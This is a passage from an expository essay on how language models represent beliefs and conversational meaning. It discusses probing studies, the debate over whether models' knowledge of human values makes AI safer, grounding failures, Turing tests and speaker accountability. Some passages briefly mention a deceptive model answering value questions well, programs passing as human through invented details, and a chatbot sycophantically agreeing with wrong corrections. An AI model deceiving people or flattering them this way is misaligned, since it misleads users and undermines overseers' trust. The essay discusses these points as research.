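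The test designers decided what George and Lisa mean, and scoring depends on readers finding that meaning obvious. Real speakers sometimes mean something that most readers miss. In 2020 Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy published a collection of tweets that the writers had labelled as sarcastic or not. Other readers often disagreed with the writers, and the best sarcasm-detection programs of the time did much worse on these tweets than on tweets labelled by other methods. Like the e-mail senders in Kruger's experiment, the writers knew something that was not obvious from their words, so a model that agreed perfectly with readers would repeat the readers' mistakes.

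### Finding a belief inside a model

Some researchers look for representations of belief in a model's internal numbers. They usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier like the one that identified the author's type in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia.

A probe can find information in a language model that the model does not use. Someone could estimate a patient's income from the address in a doctor's file, for example, but the doctor may never consider income when choosing a treatment. One could test this by changing the address and seeing whether the prescription changes. Researchers test language models similarly, with an *intervention*. They change the numbers that seem to represent a character's belief, leave the text as it was, and check whether the output changes to fit the new belief. The sentiment neuron passed a test of this kind.

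Wentao Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed models as they read stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, then may or may not see a colleague swap it for almond milk. From the activity in certain parts of the model, probes could distinguish stories in which Noor's belief was true from those in which it was false, and could separate her belief from what was true in the story. When the researchers shifted the model's activity along the directions the probes had found, its answers to questions about beliefs changed considerably. Shifting it along the same directions also affected its answers to questions about what characters would do, which makes it less likely that the shift had only made the model favour one of the possible answers.

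This shows that something connected with Noor's belief influences the answers, but not how the model arrives at it. Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, for very simple stories. Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the text may or may not mention that one of them can see the other. The researchers copied internal numbers from the model's reading of one story into its reading of another, and checked whether the answer changed as their account predicted. On that account, the model works roughly as follows:

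1. It gives each character, object and drink a label that records its order in the story, such as "first character".
2. It stores the labels for Bob and the bottle together with the drink that he put in it.
3. When a question asks what Bob believes is in the bottle, it uses the labels for Bob and the bottle to find the label of the drink, and then uses that label to find the word "beer".
4. If the text mentions that Carla can see Bob, the model adds a label for this, which lets it use what Bob did when a question asks what Carla believes.

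This is more than association between words, because Carla's belief depends on whether she could see what happened. But it is much simpler than the inferential view's calculation about the stopped driver. The text states who saw what, so the model doesn't need to use probabilities or weigh different accounts of what Carla might be thinking. It tracks who had access to which fact, which is all a careful human reader would need to do for these stories.

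Both studies used models trained to follow instructions. In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes recovered characters' beliefs more accurately from larger models, and that training after pretraining improved accuracy further. So pretraining may provide some of the representation of beliefs, and post-training may improve it. The best examples of a network acquiring such a representation from prediction alone are still the simpler ones, such as Andreas's artificial encyclopedia.

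Models also represent the person they are talking to. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on a version of Llama 2 to estimate a user's age, gender, education and social class from the conversation. Changing the model's internal estimate changed its advice. For example, when the estimate was changed to a poorer user, the model could suggest a different trip in response to the same request. The researchers knew each user's traits because they had generated the training conversations with another model, which played users with assigned traits. But an invented working-class user may reflect that model's stereotypes of how working-class people talk. The probes may therefore have learned to detect stereotypes, in which case the interventions would show that stereotypes affect the advice.

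No intervention of this kind has yet settled what a model represents about a real writer's private belief. To settle it, researchers would have to know the belief independently, find a representation of it in the model, and show that changing the representation affects how the model continues the writer's text. Studies of real writers, such as the conference reviewers, had an independent way to check the truth but did not look inside the models. The studies that did intervene on representations used invented characters, Noor and Bob.

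### The dispute about human values

Most of these studies concern one person at a time. A related dispute is over whether language models have learned what people in general want and, if so, whether that is a reason to worry less about powerful AI.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) argues that GPT-4 made human values look much easier to specify. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had warned for years that this was very hard. Soares illustrated the problem with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If the broom's only goal is a full cauldron, it will keep pouring and flood the workshop, because nobody told it about the other things people care about. Anyone can now describe the flooded workshop to GPT-4, ask whether the apprentice would be pleased,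 and get a sensible answer. Barnett's argument implies that GPT-4 could serve as a fairly good measure of how people judge outcomes, at least in ordinary cases.

Barnett argued that people now had a system they could consult about what humans value, long before any AI became dangerously capable, and that the earlier arguments had suggested this would be hard to get. He did not claim that GPT-4 shares those judgements, and he did not think the earlier writers had expected an advanced AI to be ignorant of human values.

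Yudkowsky and others replied that he had misread them. They had always expected a sufficiently intelligent system to learn what people want, because that is a fact about the world. They thought the difficulty was getting the system to act for the sake of what people want. Rob Bensinger, who also worked at the institute, had made this distinction in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. A con artist, for example, is more dangerous to his victim when he understands exactly what she hopes for.

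Critics also doubted that judging ordinary cases well would be enough. If a powerful system searches millions of plans for the one GPT-4 rates highest, it may find one that GPT-4 rates highly by mistake. Any imperfect test has this problem when people try hard to pass it. We can't infer from GPT-4's good answers about cauldrons how it would judge plans unlike anything people have written about.

Part of the disagreement is about what various people meant before 2023, and evidence about language models can't settle that. But Barnett is right that models can report ordinary human judgements well. Text is an unusually good source for these judgements because people constantly write down what they approve of, and a predictor learns the majority view most easily. However, these are shared opinions, and the studies of individuals show that it can be much harder to tell what a particular person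 thinks.

His critics are right that a model could know what people want without being moved by it, and the tests in these studies could not distinguish the two. A deceptive model would also have reason to answer the questions about George and Lisa correctly. The mouldy crisps example shows only that a model can state a fact about someone's mind and then fail to take it into account, without any hostile motive. Developers use post-training to get assistants to act on what they know about people's wishes, and in everyday use the assistants mostly do. To find out whether a model would still do so when it could gain by ignoring those wishes, researchers would have to observe it in such situations, as one would with the con artist.

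## Whether understanding requires taking part in the conversation

Schober and Clark's overhearers made more mistakes than the addressees did, so staying out of a conversation can make a listener less accurate. The stronger objection is that even a listener who never made a mistake would not fully understand the conversation. Suppose a detective has tapped two people's telephones for years, knows their history as well as they do, and always guesses correctly what each of them means. Supporters of the cooperative view would say that he still lacks something, because neither of them is talking to him. He can't ask what a remark meant, nobody rephrases a sentence for his benefit, and his interpretation makes no difference to what the two agree on.

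### How two people settle on a name

Much of the evidence that people work out meanings together comes from experiments with tangrams, the abstract figures that Schober and Clark also used. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated pairs of Stanford students on either side of a screen, each with the same twelve figures. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each of the eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time.

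One director first said that a figure looked like a person ice skating, except with two arms stuck out in front. In the second round he asked about "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and by the fourth he said only "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of times they spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

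The shortening might have other explanations. A director near the end of a round has few cards left to distinguish, so he can say less. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that this effect should be equally strong in every round, but descriptions shrank by 4.6 words from one card to the next in the first round and by only 0.4 in the sixth. This evidence is weak, though, because a description of eight words has little room to shrink. Practice might also make people brief, but Krauss and Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that people who spoke into a tape recorder, with no listener to respond, shortened repeated descriptions less, even though they had practice too.

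The matcher often did more than say "okay". When one director called a figure "the rabbit", his partner answered only with a drawn-out "uh". He then added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and she accepted that. He would presumably have stopped at "the rabbit" if she had not hesitated, so her hesitation helped shape the description.

Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive signs that the listener has understood, rather than just waiting for a complaint. The listener may nod or say "uh huh", keep paying attention, or make a suitable next remark. People also adapt their checks to what is at stake. Someone taking down a telephone number usually repeats the digits, and someone giving an unusual surname spells it. An unsuitable next remark reveals a misunderstanding. In a film scene that Clark and Brennan quote, Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants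 him to meet Mr Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. Groucho can correct this at once, but he would not know to correct an eavesdropper who made the same mistake.

However, two people can finish such a task without seeing the figures in the same way. One pair in the 1986 experiment never agreed on what a figure looked like, and the director eventually called it "your monk and my machine-gun". Both knew which card he meant. A third person who had learned both names could have picked out the card just as well, although he would have had no say in what to call it.

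### Language models as partners

In 2024 Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested whether models that accept images would develop short names in games of this kind. Some of the models could follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but their usual training had not led them to shorten their own. When the researchers pushed them to do so, only some, such as GPT-4, managed it. In 2025 Hua and Artzi, with Evan Wang, trained language models on examples of people forming such conventions, which made the models significantly better at forming them.

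A partner who doesn't check what people mean can do more harm than one who tediously repeats full descriptions. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 conversations between people in which one person was teaching, giving emotional support or asking for a donation. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to count three kinds of message: requests to clarify what the other person meant, questions asking for more information, and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said.

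In one lesson, for example, a student says she is the leader of her class, which is like being the president or mayor. The teacher asks whether she means a head girl. GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her and remarked that it was a big responsibility. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each kind of message in two of the three settings:

| Kind of message | People giving support | GPT-3.5 giving support | People teaching | GPT-3.5 teaching |
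|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for more information | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Only acknowledges | 12.9 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 5.7 |
| Asks what was meant | 3.1 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Overall, the researchers found that the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to do any of these things, but the gap varied a good deal. GPT-3.5 asked for more information about as often as the teachers did, though it tended to ask at different points in the conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its choice of when to ask agreed with people's at about 0.11. People did not agree closely with each other either, averaging about 0.38 across the three kinds of message, so there is often more than one good moment to ask a question.

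In a second study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared real users' conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat to conversations in which a person played the assistant. They report that users asked the chatbots for clarification in 6% of turns, while the chatbots asked users for it in 2%, and that users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did.

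The first comparison is weaker evidence against chatbots than it seems, because the people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. But users corrected a chatbot in 18% of their turns and a human assistant in only 3%. The chatbots also gave far more than the user had asked for in 45% of their replies, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The two sets of conversations involved different tasks, so some of these differences may come from what people wanted.

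A chatbot that guesses may even be following good conversational practice. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think that people try to minimise their combined effort. A chatbot answers in seconds, and its answer shows the user how it interpreted the question, so a wrong guess followed by a correction may take less effort than a question followed by an answer. This is a reasonable defence when someone wants a slogan for a poster, but a poor one when someone describes chest pains, because that person may act on the first answer. Corrections also don't always work. On one of the services, users signalled a problem in 12% of their first turns and in 30% of turns straight after another problem. Some requests are simply hard, which would produce the same pattern, but many misunderstandings remain after the first attempt to clear them up.

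Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 real opening messages. Depending on the message, a model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question, or just answer. Random choice would be right a third of the time, but models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23%. They did worse than chance because they nearly always just answered. They correctly did so for 96% of the messages that needed no question, but asked the appropriate kind of question for only about 2% of the others.

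The scoring is debatable. The researchers chose the messages with a program that predicts from a user's opening message how the user will respond later. Its predictions were only somewhat better than guessing, although the researchers kept only the messages for which it was confident and correct. Some messages clearly need clarification, such as "I need to remove a heart". But the test also counts asking for clarification as the correct response when someone asks what causes tailbone pain, and many people would prefer a list of causes. When the researchers used a similar program to tell a small Llama model when to ask, the model's score rose to 54%. The test favoured this program because it had learned from the same kind of data that determined the correct answers.

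The models in these two studies date from early 2025 or before and have since been replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current assistant asks questions. The studies are more useful as evidence about what causes the problem.

### What post-training changes

Post-training should help. Cheng and Cotterell seem right that human preferences carry a signal about successful communication, since people presumably dislike replies that misunderstand them.

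In the earlier of the two studies, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it repeatedly. They first trained it to imitate example conversations, which had no measurable effect on how well it matched people's choice of when to check understanding. They then trained it to favour replies rated highly in a preference dataset. The match worsened for all three kinds of message as this second stage continued, with an average correlation of −0.79 between the amount of training and the match.

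The second stage mainly changed when the model asked for more information, acknowledged what people said, or asked what they meant. By the end, it asked for more information in 16% of its turns instead of 20%, but acknowledged what people said in 19% instead of 12%. It hardly ever asked what someone meant, before or after. A set of Llama models trained on real human preferences showed a clearer decline. On average, they produced the three kinds of message 7% less often with one training method and 12% less often with another, and their agreement with people about when to do so fell by about 40% with both.

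One possible reason is that 13.8% of the preferred replies in the preference data used for Mistral contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. These data were synthetic, but a person comparing two replies might well make the same choice, because a reply that answers the question looks more helpful than one that asks another, and the rater doesn't have to live with the consequences of a wrong guess. Shaikh and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding models for how whole conversations go. A model can learn from human judgements whether it has communicated successfully, but only if the judges have seen enough of the conversation to know.

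Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask questions where needed improved its timing somewhat, but it still asked for clarification at the wrong moments. With these instructions, it asked for more information in 42% of its turns, compared with 28% for people giving emotional support.

### Whether people notice the imitation

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away because it never really understood the conversation. It could pass for B in small talk, but not when the bear attacked. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a related test in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

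In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported such a test with five-minute conversations. Each interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time and then chose which one was human. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%. They picked GPT-4o, without those instructions, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, 23% of the time.

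The prediction that people would quickly see through any imitation was therefore wrong, at least for five minutes of typed conversation. But Bender and Koller expected trouble only when someone needed help, and the interrogators needed none. A misunderstanding had no consequences for them, and small talk was their most common way of questioning the two candidates. The result for ELIZA also shows how little it can take to persuade some people. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) cites a study in which language models still behaved quite differently from people in games where players debate until they reach a consensus.

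The result is also weak evidence about text-only predictors, since GPT-4.5 had been through post-training. It does not show that the interrogators and GPT-4.5 understood each other, either. Piwek (2024) notes in *Are conversational large language models speakers?* that many researchers now doubt that passing such a test is a sign of thinking, though it may be a sign of skill at deception. For example, a program playing a human might mention weekend plans that it does not have, and nobody will later ask it how the weekend went.

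### Being held to what one says

For some philosophers, that last point matters more than whether a program sounds human. Robert Brandom, whose work Piwek draws on, holds that an assertion is a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says it is raining may not then say it is dry. Others may ask how she knows, and she should have an answer, such as that the roof tiles are wet. Brandom thinks this game explains how language can represent the world at all. If so, a system that produces sentences without taking responsibility for them is not fully using language.

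In July 2024, Piwek asked two chatbots to multiply two large numbers and then disputed their answers. Gemini always agreed with him, even when he was plainly wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, promised each time to redo the calculation. Piwek thinks neither reacted like a speaker who cares about what she has contributed and what others think of it. These were a few informal trials with models that developers have since replaced, and a newer model might well defend a correct answer. But that would not satisfy Piwek, because he defines speaking as something a person does and requires the person to care. He leaves it as an open challenge to say what else text generation would need to count as speaking.

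In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes two things that this argument conflates. A system can respond to the norms of conversation, for example by correcting itself when someone objects. It can also treat its claims as commitments that others may hold it to. Leighton thinks language models already do the first but not the second, and that the first is enough to make them participants in linguistic practice, though not responsible speakers.

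This seems to describe chatbots better than a flat yes or no. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund, the customer can rely on the promise, quote it, and complain if the money doesn't arrive, but she will complain to the shop rather than the chatbot. Punishing the chatbot would make no sense, because it has nothing to lose. A human employee would also speak for the shop, but he would have to explain himself to his manager.

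Still, it is doubtful that understanding requires accountability. Leighton mentions a two-year-old who communicates successfully by saying "want" and pointing at a cookie, without the elaborate intentions that Grice describes. Nobody holds a child of that age to much of what she says, yet she understands a good deal of what her parents tell her. Adults who have no stake in a conversation can understand it too. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, point out that nobody can make a bet with someone who doesn't accept it. Suppose June offers David a bet in a café. A bookmaker at the next table may understand the terms and the odds better than David does, but only David can accept the bet, and only he will owe June money if he loses. Having a role in the bet would not help the bookmaker understand it better.

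### Reading other people's letters

Historians are in much the same position as the bookmaker, and they understand letters that nobody meant them to see. A distinction from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs can explain part of historians' success. In a conversation, both parties share responsibility for understanding, but a writer has "distant responsibility", which means that she alone tries to make sure readers *should* be able to understand. She can't see a puzzled face, so she has reason to be clear the first time. Clark and Brennan add that anyone can reread a letter later, unlike speech, which doesn't remain available.

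The historian may even understand a letter better than the person who received it. Suppose a minister writes to an ambassador that "our friend" will visit him soon. The ambassador thinks she means a banker, but a century later a historian learns from the minister's diary that she meant a spy. So taking part in an exchange is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding what somebody meant in it.

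Supporters of the cooperative view can point out that the historian learned to read people by living among them. But in a machine, following a partner's words and helping to choose them may be separate abilities. Some of the models that Hua and Artzi tested could follow shortened names without developing any of their own. Those models used images and had post-training, so the results don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

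The cooperative view is stronger where the speaker has not yet made up her mind. Speakers don't always have a definite intention for the listener to find, though most of this debate assumes they do. Someone who says "let's do something nice on Saturday" may have nothing particular in mind, and even an overhearer with perfect insight would know only that she was undecided. If her friend suggests the beach and she agrees, the friend has not inferred what the "something" is. The two of them have decided it together, just as the pairs made up names for tangrams that had none.

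Requests to chatbots are often like this. Shaikh and colleagues give "write me a resume" as an example of an underspecified request. The message leaves out some facts the chatbot needs, such as where the user has worked. But she may also not have decided what sort of job she wants or how to present a two-year gap, and a better model of her mind would not supply those decisions. A good question might lead her to make them. The chatbot would then have helped to determine what she wanted, which the detective listening to other people's calls can never do.

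Agreements that a user and a chatbot reach in this way may not last, whereas two friends can keep using a private name for years. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Sterken and Kirkpatrick treat conversations that exceed this limit as a basic obstacle to the model's tracking context as people do. Once the part of the conversation in which they agreed on "the ice skater" no longer fits within the limit, the user will have to describe the figure again unless some other record of the agreement reaches the model.
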